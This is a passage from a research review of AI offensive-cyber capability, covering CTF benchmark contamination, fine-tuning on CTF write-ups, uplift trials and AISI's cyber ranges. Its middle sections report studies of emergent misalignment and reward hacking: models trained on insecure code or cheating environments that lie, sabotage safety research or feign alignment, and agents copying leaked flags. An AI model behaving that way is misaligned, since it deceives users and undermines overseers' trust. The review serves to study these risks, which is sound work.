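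Differences in web access probably explain much of the gap between CAISI's findings and those of Lee and colleagues. CAISI's agents could reach the internet, but they had to decide to search it with their programming tools. Lee and colleagues' agents had a dedicated search tool and were told to use it. Greater ability is unlikely to explain the gap, because Lee and colleagues used older, weaker models than GPT-5. One of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was also among the models for which CAISI found no successful look-up on Cybench.

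How much a model can look up also depends on which challenges are used. Competitors had posted solutions to many Cybench tasks, but the answers to the NYU benchmark were also available in a single package. An agent that searches for a challenge by name may find the flag on the first page of results if the challenge is well documented, or nothing useful if it is obscure.

The detection method can make the figures too low or too high. Searching only for copied flags misses an agent that reads a write-up, closes the page and repeats the steps, while counting every visit to a CTF website includes harmless research. CAISI's logs also came from tests designed for other purposes, with different numbers of runs for different models, so an average across them depends partly on how often CAISI tested the models that look up solutions.

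Readers therefore cannot correct published scores by subtracting one general look-up rate. A rate from one test applies to another only if the agents had similar web access, instructions and challenges. For a single benchmark, the most useful figure is the share of passes that still count after someone checks the logs. Private challenges and live competitions reduce the need for such corrections, but they have their own drawbacks.

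### What a recalled flag is worth

A recalled flag is a fact about one puzzle, like the location of Juice Shop's score board. It adds a point to a model's score without showing that the model can find or exploit a flaw. A flag copied from a website also adds a point, but it shows only that the agent can search.

Remembered methods are more valuable. *AICrypto* found that models did well on familiar mistakes, such as encrypting the same message twice with keys that share a component, but worse on problems that required new mathematical ideas. Wang and colleagues also describe models misapplying familiar attacks. In one challenge, o4-mini tried a technique that works only under certain conditions without checking whether they held. In another, a model kept trying standard ways to break the encryption and ignored an unusual relationship between the messages that it needed to solve the challenge.

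*PentestEval* shows that models often fail to write a working attack even when given published information about the flaw. In one stage, the models received a description of a flaw and details of how to exploit it, and had to write an attack that worked on the target. On average, 26% of their attempts achieved the intended effect. A simpler program that looked for a ready-made attack in Metasploit's public database succeeded in 5.6% of cases, so the models were doing more than retrieval. The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and current ones would probably do much better.

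An inflated score can therefore mislead both people who worry about attackers and people who hope to use a model for defence. If a model passes 40 out of 100 old challenges but copied the answers to 15, only the other 25 are evidence that it can solve such challenges. Those 25 may still show considerable ability, so the model isn't necessarily harmless. Even if a model looks nothing up during a test, it may have learned general methods from write-ups, particularly if its developer deliberately trained it on such material.

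## What does a model learn from deliberately insecure material?

Language models that train on public CTF challenges get better at solving other CTF challenges. It is much less clear whether they get better at breaking into real networks, because the experiments used the same kind of puzzle for training and testing. Training on insecure code can also make a model behave badly on subjects unrelated to computers. This mostly stops happening when the training examples explain that someone wanted the insecure code for a good reason. A similar explanation on a web page may not prevent the bad behavior in a model pretrained on that page.

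### Gains on new challenges

The clearest figures come from two experiments in August 2025 in which Amazon researchers fine-tuned Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* used 486 recorded solutions to 274 challenges. *Cyber-Zero* used 9,464 training examples based on public write-ups. Both teams tested their models on 323 challenges from InterCode (high-school level), NYU CTF Bench (university level) and Cybench (professional level). The table shows the share of challenges that the largest model, with 32 billion weights, solved.

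| Extra training | InterCode (91 challenges) | NYU CTF Bench (192) | Cybench (40) | All 323 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| CTF-Dojo, 486 examples | 83.5% | 10.4% | 17.5% | 31.9% |
| Cyber-Zero, 9,464 examples | 82.4% | 13.5% | 17.5% | 33.4% |

The model therefore went from solving about 71 challenges to solving 103 with CTF-Dojo and 108 with Cyber-Zero. Smaller models improved as well. The solve rate of the version with 8 billion weights rose from 13.3% to 18.9% with CTF-Dojo and to 23.2% with Cyber-Zero.

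The Cybench gain is large as a percentage but amounts to only five more challenges solved, from two to seven out of 40. The starting score may also have been unluckily low, since a Qwen3 model less than half the size solved five without any extra training. Both papers report the same starting scores for all three model sizes, so they presumably share one set of baseline runs, and bad luck in those runs would have inflated the gains in both. The overall improvement is too large and too consistent across models to be explained by an unlucky baseline.

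Overlap between training and test challenges probably doesn't explain it either. CTF-Dojo removed only the three challenges that also appeared in the tests. It kept one from picoCTF's 2019 competition, which could have made InterCode's challenges more familiar, since they also come from picoCTF. But Cyber-Zero excluded whole competitions, and its gain on InterCode was almost as large (16.5 points, compared with 17.6).

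Neither rule covers Qwen3's pretraining data. If that data included write-ups of the test challenges, the extra training might have helped the model use solutions it had already partly memorized. This is unlikely to account for most of the gain, because few models can reproduce old flags.

### Attack knowledge or better working habits?

CTF-Dojo scored nearly as high as Cyber-Zero with about a twentieth of the examples. If the models had mainly been learning facts about particular attacks, the larger set should have helped more. A few hundred examples may be enough to teach a model how to work through a challenge, for instance to look at the files first and to try something else when a command fails. Cyber-Zero reports that its trained agents were better at reading messy output and got stuck less often.

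The examples in both sets record the work of other models, including DeepSeek-V3, which solved 30.3% of the test challenges. The trained Qwen3 model solved only slightly more, so it may have learned as much from DeepSeek's way of working as from the public challenges.

More training material still improved scores. CTF-Dojo's rose almost in a straight line as the number of examples grew. The model with 14 billion weights solved 58.2% of InterCode after training on a tenth of Cyber-Zero's challenges, slightly less than before training, and 73.6% after training on all of them. Cyber-Zero attributes this to the variety of the challenges, but the smaller set also contained fewer examples in total, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

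CTF-Dojo also tested six models on 658 challenges, with and without write-ups from which the flags had been removed. Only 150 of the challenges had a matching write-up. On average, the models solved 217 challenges with the write-ups and 168 without them. Since the gain was only 49, the write-up made no difference for many of the 150 challenges, either because the model could already solve the challenge or because it still couldn't.

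Cyber-Zero provides some evidence on whether a model could learn the same skills from ordinary programming. It tested SWE-agent-LM, a pair of models that other researchers had trained to repair software. The larger one solved 12.7% of the challenges, compared with 23.2% for a general model of the same size and generation. The smaller one solved none, but it had largely stopped following instructions. These results are stronger evidence that too much narrow training can damage a model than that programming skill is useless for security.

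*Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training security models, found that among models with the same starting point, training aimed at coding sometimes made CTF performance much worse and sometimes clearly improved it. The report attributes the difference to whether the training material taught the reasoning that security tasks need. Security material therefore seems to teach something that developers cannot rely on ordinary code to teach.

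Models can also learn from flaws in real software. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a model that practised reproducing specific, known bugs in open-source projects. The bugs came from OSS-Fuzz, an automated testing service for open-source software, which supplied tens of thousands of confirmed cases, far more than the 658 challenges in CTF-Dojo. If every teaching range disappeared from the web, a developer with enough resources could still train a model on these bugs. Small teams would lose more, because ranges provide ready-made tasks of graded difficulty, with explanations.

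### From puzzles to defended systems

Unlike a CTF player, a criminal who attacks a company doesn't know whether there is a way in, and may get caught while looking. The 32 extra challenges that the CTF-Dojo model solved are good evidence that it learned to solve new puzzles, but hardly any evidence about its chances against a monitored network.

He and colleagues conclude from their review of 81 papers that CTF-style tests tend to overestimate what agents can do in the real world. They also list PACEbench, a 2025 benchmark that put some targets behind a web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious requests. Every agent scored zero on those tasks. Those agents are more than a year old, and current models may well get past such a filter. But the result shows that agents can do much worse against defended targets than open ones, which a CTF score would not have revealed.

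Tests on real software narrow the gap somewhat. *Feyospace-v1* uses CyberGym, in which an agent must reproduce known flaws in open-source programs. Its untrained model repeatedly submitted candidate solutions and used the checker's feedback to guide its search, while the trained one needed fewer submissions. That skill is useful outside a game, and could help a defender confirm a bug report as easily as it could help an attacker. Still, no one defends the target in this test, and the agent does not have to break into a network on its own.

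General models have overtaken the specialised ones. In CTF-Dojo's own comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 39.0% of the challenges, more than either trained Qwen3 model. In the later *Reveree* tests, Opus 4.7 solved nearly all of the reverse-engineering challenges from picoCTF and about half of those from NYU CTF Bench. The trained Qwen3 models still matter because people can download such models and run them without a company monitoring what they do.

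Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much their models' skill depends on public ranges, because the companies do not disclose their training data. Opus 4.7 may have been trained on thousands of write-ups or on private challenges, or it may have become better at reasoning and programming in general. The gains from CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero do not settle this, because a small model with little security training has more to learn from 486 examples than a large one already trained on most of the web. To measure how much the public material contributes, a developer would have to train the same model with and without it.

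### Insecure code and unrelated misbehaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on conversations in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which appeared in the training data. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in other areas.

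The experiment's best-known figure, that about 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The lower figure is a better estimate of how often the model would misbehave in general. But the rate on the eight questions rose to 65% when the researchers made the prompts look like coding tasks.

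Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models that had from 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They used 5,400 examples for training and kept 600 for checking. Any fine-tuning can weaken a model's good behaviour a little, so they trained a second copy of each model on secure code and counted only the difference between the two. Their test had 240 unfinished sentences for the models to complete. In one, the speaker imagines somebody betraying their trust. When DeepSeek-V3.1 had been trained on secure code, it wrote that the speaker ended the friendship; when it had been trained on insecure code, it wrote that the speaker confronted the person with a gun.

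GPT-4o became misaligned again. Of the 12 open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and a large Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both of their training runs. Three others did so in one run, and seven in neither. The effect is real, but a developer who fine-tunes a small model on insecure code may never see it. It is more worrying for the large models that most people use.

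Stopping training early is a possible remedy. In the runs that produced misalignment, the models had learned on average 93% of the insecure-coding task before their other behaviour changed measurably. In five of the seven runs, Schreiber and Goldstein could have stopped early with at least 90% of the task learned and no statistically significant misalignment, though a smaller change might already have been present. When they used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3 model also behaved much like the fully trained one, so stopping early had partly hidden the misalignment in that case.

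This side effect is a practical concern for a security company, which might fine-tune a model on vulnerable code to recognise flaws and then give it access to customers' systems. An attacker who wants a hacking tool has less reason to care whether it also gives bad medical advice. If insecure material does make models less trustworthy, it probably harms defenders more than attackers.

### When a teacher asks for the insecure code

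Betley and colleagues also ran a control experiment that is closer to what training ranges do. They kept the insecure code the same but changed the users' requests so that each one explicitly asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on secure programming. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers suggested that this was because the requests gave the assistant a harmless reason to write insecure code.

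On this account, the deception causes the misalignment, rather than the flawed code itself. A model may learn something like "mislead the user" from code with hidden flaws, and then apply it widely. This fits a result from Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, in which GPT-4o's misalignment rose most on a test of deception, by 23.1 percentage points, compared with 13.4 points on their general test.

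Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found in *Conditional misalignment* that the educational framing works less completely than it first seemed. They trained GPT-4.1 on the same educational examples, and its misalignment rate on the usual eight questions was close to zero. When they placed the questions in a message about preparing materials for a class, the average rate rose to 7.1%. Asked about women and men in this way, one model replied that women belong in the kitchen. Copies trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same message, so the message alone was not enough to cause the misalignment.

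With GPT-4o, the same kind of prompt produced only 0.3%. The size of the effect depends on the model, and two models are too few to work out why. The label seems to remove most of the misalignment but sometimes leaves some that appears in conversations resembling the training examples. That is a drawback for teaching, because a model that helps with security courses will have such conversations.

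Most material from training ranges should be safer than the original insecure-code examples. A write-up of a Juice Shop challenge makes it obvious that the shop is a practice target that the author is allowed to attack, so nobody is being deceived. The source code of a vulnerable application is a more doubtful case, because a single file may contain a flaw but no warning. If a developer separated such files from their documentation and used them as answers to ordinary programming questions, the result would closely resemble the data that caused the trouble.

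This remains an inference from one set of coding examples. CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero measured only how many challenges their models solved, so they offer no evidence on whether practice in attacking changed the models' behaviour in other conversations. Anyone who trains a security model could easily check this by giving it Schreiber and Goldstein's sentences, preferably with some prompts that mention classes and hacking exercises, and comparing its answers with those the model gave before the training.

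### Practice environments that reward cheating

An environment can also be unintentionally insecure if the program that scores the model has a flaw. A model training there by trial and error may learn to get full marks without doing the task, for example by making a faulty test pass, which researchers call reward hacking. CTF environments have this risk too. The CTF-Dojo team found four bugs in the collection it used. If a model practised on a challenge with a leaked answer, like the one CAISI discovered, training would reward it for finding the leak.

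In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of models that learned to cheat in coding environments like those it uses for its own products. Learning to cheat also led the models to cooperate with malicious people, try to sabotage AI safety research, and pretend to share their developers' aims. Ordinary safety training then made them behave well in chats, but according to Dubiński and colleagues, up to 70% of the misalignment remained in some tests where the models acted as agents.

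Anthropic had more success when it told the models during training that cheating was acceptable. They still cheated, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. Like the educational control, this technique, called inoculation prompting, gives the model an innocent explanation for what it is doing. Anthropic has begun using it to train its commercial models.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result outside Anthropic. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a set of 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on a set of ten measures. With a prompt that called cheating acceptable, they scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. In another replication, Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from such prompts, so whether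 they help may depend on the model or the environment.

Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation, like the educational framing, can leave hidden misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When they repeated the instruction in a later test on other subjects, 21.6% of the model's answers were misaligned. The rate was 11.6% when GPT-4.1 itself, rather than another model, had written the training answers. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training examples cut the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts and reasoned in writing, which may partly explain its better results.

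### Would a label work in pretraining?

In all of these experiments, the explanation is in the same conversation as the behaviour. Most models instead see a public walkthrough during pretraining, as one page among billions. Jose and Stastny came closest to testing whether an explanation still helps when the model has only read about it beforehand.

Researchers generated about 56,000 articles and other documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and repair weaknesses. Llama-3.3-70B was trained on these, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text, before it was trained in the environment with the faulty tests. The documents led the model to describe reward hacking favourably and defend this view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that were not trained on the documents. Its four training runs scored between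 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. It also learned to cheat sooner, probably because the documents described the tricks as well as presenting them favourably.

If this carries over to security material, a web page's "for educational use only" label may do little. A model could repeat the label when asked about the page and still generalise badly from later training. More encouragingly, Jose and Stastny found that documents could steer the model when they created a new association instead of contradicting an old one. After training on documents saying that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat reasoned that way more often. The researchers suspect that Llama already associated cheating with bad character, and that 200 million tokens of friendly articles were too few to undo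 that association. CTF challenges may not have that problem. Almost everything written about them presents them as a legitimate sport, so the label would agree with what the model has already learned.

Insecure material should also do less harm as a small part of pretraining than as fine-tuning data. In Betley's experiment, every example showed the assistant itself writing insecure code, whereas a blog walkthrough describes what someone else did. Pretraining is also followed by extensive training to be a helpful assistant. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation, its misalignment fell to 0.1% on the standard questions and 0.41% with a prompt that resembled the coding examples.

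Diluting insecure code with other data is less reassuring on its own. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, and GPT-4o seemed aligned on the standard questions even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. With the coding prompt, its misalignment rate was 25.0% for that mixture and 22.3% when 20% was insecure code, and some misalignment remained at 5%. Security exercises surely make up a much smaller share of a web crawl than that, but nobody knows whether the effect vanishes below some level.

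*Countdown-Code* (2026) gives another reason for caution about small amounts of such material. In its experiments, even a trace of cheating in the fine-tuning examples made some models cheat in later trial-and-error training, which they had otherwise resisted doing. But the cheating was simple and confined to code, and the examples were demonstrations for the model to imitate, which teach a much stronger lesson than a stray walkthrough in pretraining.

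A direct test would be expensive but feasible. Researchers could pretrain three copies of a small model, one on ordinary text, one on the same text plus some labelled walkthroughs, and one on that same mix with the labels removed. All three would then go through the same assistant training and the same tests of hacking skill and general behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that small models may be poorly suited to studying emergent misalignment, so a clean result would be more convincing if a large developer repeated it at full scale.

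## How much does AI help unskilled attackers?

An AI model that can attack computers helps only criminals who can use it. In a large trial with 2025 chatbots, people with little hacking skill gained a modest advantage at most. By spring 2026, AI agents could complete the same challenges almost unaided, so the user's skill mattered much less. Reports of AI-assisted attacks rose that autumn. Nobody has measured how much of the models' ability comes from public training ranges.

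### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial compares two groups of similar people on the same tasks. Researchers choose at random who may use AI, and the others usually get a search engine, because a real attacker would have one. If 30% of people finish a task with AI and 20% finish it without, the uplift is 10 percentage points.

People who choose to use AI may be keener or more skilled than people who don't. Random assignment balances such differences between groups, apart from chance. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes an earlier study at Meta that did not use random assignment. Its 62 volunteers, half of them experts in attacking computers, worked for an hour with a search engine, then for an hour with a search engine and the model Llama 3 405B. They may have done better in the second hour because they had warmed up, or worse because they were tired. A group that worked both hours without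 the model would have shown how large those effects were.

Even a well-run trial measures only the effect of giving particular people particular models for a fixed time, on tasks they didn't choose. Real criminals can take longer and pick easier victims, but they risk prison. The trial also tests the model as a whole, so it cannot show which part of the training data made the model helpful.

### RAND's trial of the 2025 chatbots

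The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND, a nonprofit research institute, to run such a trial on hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 157 participants, half of whom had access to AI. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and used leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants worked on three attack chains, each a series of steps that make up a complete attack.

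AI access generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a whole chain. On the easiest chain, completion rates were higher with AI by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for participants with a technical background. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI.

The result for the easiest chain is too imprecise to show that AI made no difference. Suppose, for example, that 39 novices had AI, 39 did not, and about half of them finished the chain. Chance alone would produce a gap of 18 percentage points or more in about one in nine such trials. A trial of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting an uplift only if the true uplift were at least about 32 points. The trial could easily have missed an uplift of 18 points, which would be very useful to criminals.

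The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less reliable, because both estimates contain chance error. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI may even out differences in skill, as other studies have found, but they call their own evidence for this limited.

The harder chains are more informative. Nearly everyone failed them, and with dozens of people in the AI group, that rules out a large uplift but not a small one. If AI raised the success rate from 1% to 3%, a trial with 157 people would probably not detect it, even though three times as many attackers would succeed.

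### Where the chatbots helped

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills, or enough encouragement to keep going. A beginner who has never used the standard tools can lose hours before reaching the real problem, and a chatbot is good at explaining how to start. AI seems to have helped less with carrying out the later steps.

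Among participants who completed a challenge, novices also finished 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. Neither speedup was statistically significant. Random assignment made the groups with and without AI similar at the start, but those who finished may not have been. For example, if AI helped some weaker participants to finish slowly, their times would make AI look less useful than it was.

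The models refused at least one request from half of the participants who had AI, and 40% of those refused needed three or more follow-up messages. These refusals slowed people down, so the trial measured how much 2025 models helped with their safeguards on. An attacker using a model that never refuses might gain more.

A smaller study, *Script Kiddie Uplift* by Che, Poveda and colleagues, did find a significant benefit by measuring partial progress. ("Script kiddie" is slang for an attacker who relies on other people's programs.) In the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, either with code from mid-2025 models or with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71).

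Counting steps gives a trial more information than recording only success or failure, which may be why Che and colleagues found an effect where RAND mostly did not. But an attacker who gets one step further and then gets stuck has still failed. A second analysis, which compared results task by task, also found an advantage for participants with AI code, but it was not statistically significant. The estimated chance that a random participant with AI code would outperform a random one without it was 59% (interval 46% to 72%), where 50% would mean no difference.

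Che and colleagues also report that weaker performers closed 47% of the gap to the top performers. Part of this could be a statistical artefact, because people who score badly once have often been unlucky and tend to score better the next time even without help. The size of this effect depends on how the researchers identified the weaker performers, so the 47% is less reliable than the average gain.

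### What Hack The Box saw in a competition

In March 2026, the practice platform Hack The Box published a comparison that seems to contradict the idea that beginners gain most from AI. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company analysed a three-day CTF competition with 36 challenges, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 consisted only of people. The overall solve rate was 3.2 times as high for the AI-assisted teams, but only 1.7 times as high among the top 5% of teams (27% with AI and 16% without). Weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops.

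These figures come from a competition in which teams were not randomly assigned AI. Teams that had set up an agent before the contest may have been better prepared in other ways. If so, the agents contributed less than the factor of 3.2 suggests.

The finding about weaker teams has another problem. Hack The Box apparently sorted teams by their results in the competition, which AI could have changed. If an agent had lifted a team of beginners into the middle of the ranking, Hack The Box would have counted it as a mid-level team, and the only AI-assisted teams left in the bottom group would have been those whose agents helped least. Sorting the teams by their results in earlier competitions would have avoided this.

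Although AI slowed weaker teams, Hack The Box found that it sometimes helped them solve more challenges, so "hinders rookies" is too strong a summary. The company also sells training for people, so it has an interest in concluding that AI works best for experts. The loops are still believable, because a beginner may not notice that an agent has spent an hour on a hopeless approach.

### From chatbots to agents

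RAND published its trial in May 2026, and in June it reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) that newer models had made its result out of date. The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic program in which a model runs commands on a computer by itself. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. People in the first trial had up to eight hours. The researchers put no real security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

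This test used agents, with no novices and no control group, so it does not measure uplift directly. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anybody who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges, but a beginner might not realise that a process has hung, or might give up during installation. Still, nearly all the people in the first trial had failed the harder chains, so a control group would hardly change the conclusion.

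The cost and time may be slightly too low because, in one case, the target had not returned to its original state and a model used progress that a different model had already made. A fresh target might have taken somewhat longer, but probably not the eight hours that most people had found too short. Sperisen and colleagues treat the case as a warning that agents could exploit systems whose owners have only partly cleaned up after an earlier attack.

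The chatbot result did not hold for agents because an agent leaves the user with less to do. A chatbot gives advice, but the user still has to type the commands, recognise which part of a long error message matters, report it accurately and decide when to change course. Each of these tasks requires some of the skill that a novice lacks. An agent does them itself and reads the output of every command directly, so a mistake that would have stopped a beginner delays it by only a few seconds.

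The models had also improved. RAND changed both the model and how it was used, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. RAND could have separated the two effects by also giving novices Opus 4.6 as a chatbot and running Opus 4.1 as an agent.

Agents can also use far more computing power than a conversation does. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes AISI's tests of seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two cyber ranges. Each tenfold increase in the computing power spent on an attempt improved performance by roughly the same amount, and AISI saw no sign of this levelling off. An attacker with an agent can therefore improve their chance of success by paying for a longer run, whereas somebody chatting with a model is soon limited by how much they can read and try themselves.

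Two biology trials from February 2026 also suggest that AI's help depends on what the user has to do. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices work in a real laboratory, and AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested novices on biology problems solvable at a computer, and AI helped considerably. The tasks differed in other ways, so the comparison is loose. But a novice in a laboratory still has to handle the equipment, however good the model's advice is. Most hacking has no such physical step, so the laboratory result offers little reassurance about computer attacks.

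### A hardened network with no planted way in

RAND's challenges, like most CTF challenges, had planted solutions, which helped the attacker. AISI planted none in Zero Energy, a new range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The range took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken in without human help. The table combines this result with figures from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

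| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, in part because agents reread much of the same material at each step.

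A model first completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company, only in April. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol later achieved the best result on The Last Ones in a comparison reported in The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, but it failed every attempt at Zero Energy. The newer range is therefore much harder, and the two Astra models are a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July.

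Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a comparable real company. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the network's machines had automatic protection but no people or AI systems responded to alerts, one set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked patches from September onwards. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold inside the company would, though without any passwords.

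The range was also unusually simple, with no cloud services and no real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer weak points to find, such as an employee who clicks on a bad link. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the models had no internet access and that AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since more time or better supporting software might have improved them.

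The models are very unlikely to have achieved these successes by remembering or looking up solutions, because AISI had never used the range before, had planted no solution that could leak, and had blocked web access. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. These successes are much stronger evidence of general attacking ability than a high score on old CTF challenges. They don't show whether the models could avoid detection, because nobody was trying to detect them.

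### Who can use such an agent?

AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, as Zorz points out. But the models received only a goal and worked out the attack themselves, so a novice and an expert could give such an agent much the same instruction. The user's skill might still help if a run went badly. It might also help in choosing a victim and making money from the break-in, which the test did not cover.

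For an unskilled attacker, the main obstacle then becomes getting access to a model with looser safeguards. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and reserves a more permissive version for approved security users. So the AISI result does not show that someone with an ordinary subscription can break into a company.

Attackers can avoid a company's oversight by running open-weight models. The Decoder reports that on 70 of AISI's cyber tasks, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models from four to five months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months at the start of 2025. The two models were further behind on the cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5.

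Opus 4.5 came just before Opus 4.6, one of the two models that solved all of RAND's challenges. Freely available models have probably already reached that level or will soon. If they stay several months behind the leading models, one of them could match the Astra models' result on Zero Energy during 2027. That forecast could be too early or too late, because a lag measured on separate tasks may not hold for attacks that last many hours.

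### AI-assisted attacks in the autumn of 2026

Real attackers have started to use agents too. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, describes attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs, designed for authorised security testing, connect a language model to hacking tools. The agency has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, in several sectors of the economy (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers combine the frameworks with cheap open-weight models or buy access to commercial models from illegal resellers.

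The attacks have used no new weaknesses, and the agents run tools that typical attackers could already get. Agents make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, because an agent can keep going until it has checked every machine a company owns. Checking so many machines also makes the attacks noisy and fairly easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier. The agency believes that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

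The NCSC's account fits the RAND follow-up quite well, since the agents in the follow-up also attacked known kinds of flaws on systems where nobody was responding. Many real companies have left an old flaw unpatched somewhere, and until recently an attacker might never have bothered to look for it.

The report is weaker evidence that the new attackers are unskilled. The NCSC says the frameworks made their users more capable, but it has not published how many of those users were beginners. According to Martin, the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use the most prominent framework. Some of these groups could certainly have attacked without AI and found it easier to use an agent. Litvak's map showed the same pattern with earlier public tools.

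The size of the rise is also uncertain. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), published three weeks before the NCSC's post, reported that experts had not yet seen an increase in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both this and the NCSC's statement can be true. Attackers may have switched to AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway, in which case AI-assisted attacks would rise faster than attacks overall. Victims may also have become better at recognising an AI agent's work and more likely to report it.

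### The comparison nobody has made

None of these results separates the effect of public ranges from that of the rest of a model's training. For example, OpenAI's models succeeded on the Zero Energy range, which runs Microsoft's Active Directory, as does the practice lab GOAD. The models may have learned useful methods from write-ups of GOAD or from Microsoft's documentation.

No trial has compared people using a model trained on public ranges with people using an otherwise identical model trained without them. The CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero experiments made that kind of comparison only for models working alone on puzzles. The uplift figures therefore give no useful estimate of how much leaked training material adds. It could add almost nothing, even to a model that helps novices a great deal.

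A trial with people would have to be large, because one kind of training data presumably has a smaller effect than the whole model. If about half of the participants succeed, detecting an 18-point difference with 80% probability takes roughly 120 people in each group, and detecting a 5-point difference takes almost 1,600 in each.

Using AI agents makes this question much cheaper to study. Researchers could take an open-weight model with little security training and train two copies on the same general security material. One copy would also train on public ranges and their write-ups, and the other on an equal amount of other security text. Each would then attack unpublished networks hundreds of times. If both succeeded equally often, removing the ranges from training data would do little to stop attackers. If the copy trained on the ranges did clearly better, a smaller trial with novices could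 show whether the difference remains when a person has to choose the target, start the agent and notice when it gets stuck.

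## How much do defenders gain from the same skills?

AI has made it much cheaper for defenders to find flaws, and companies that repair their own software have issued large numbers of patches as a result. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, have patched only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Many organisations also install patches late. There is no good estimate of how many attacks AI has prevented.

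### The case for teaching agents to attack

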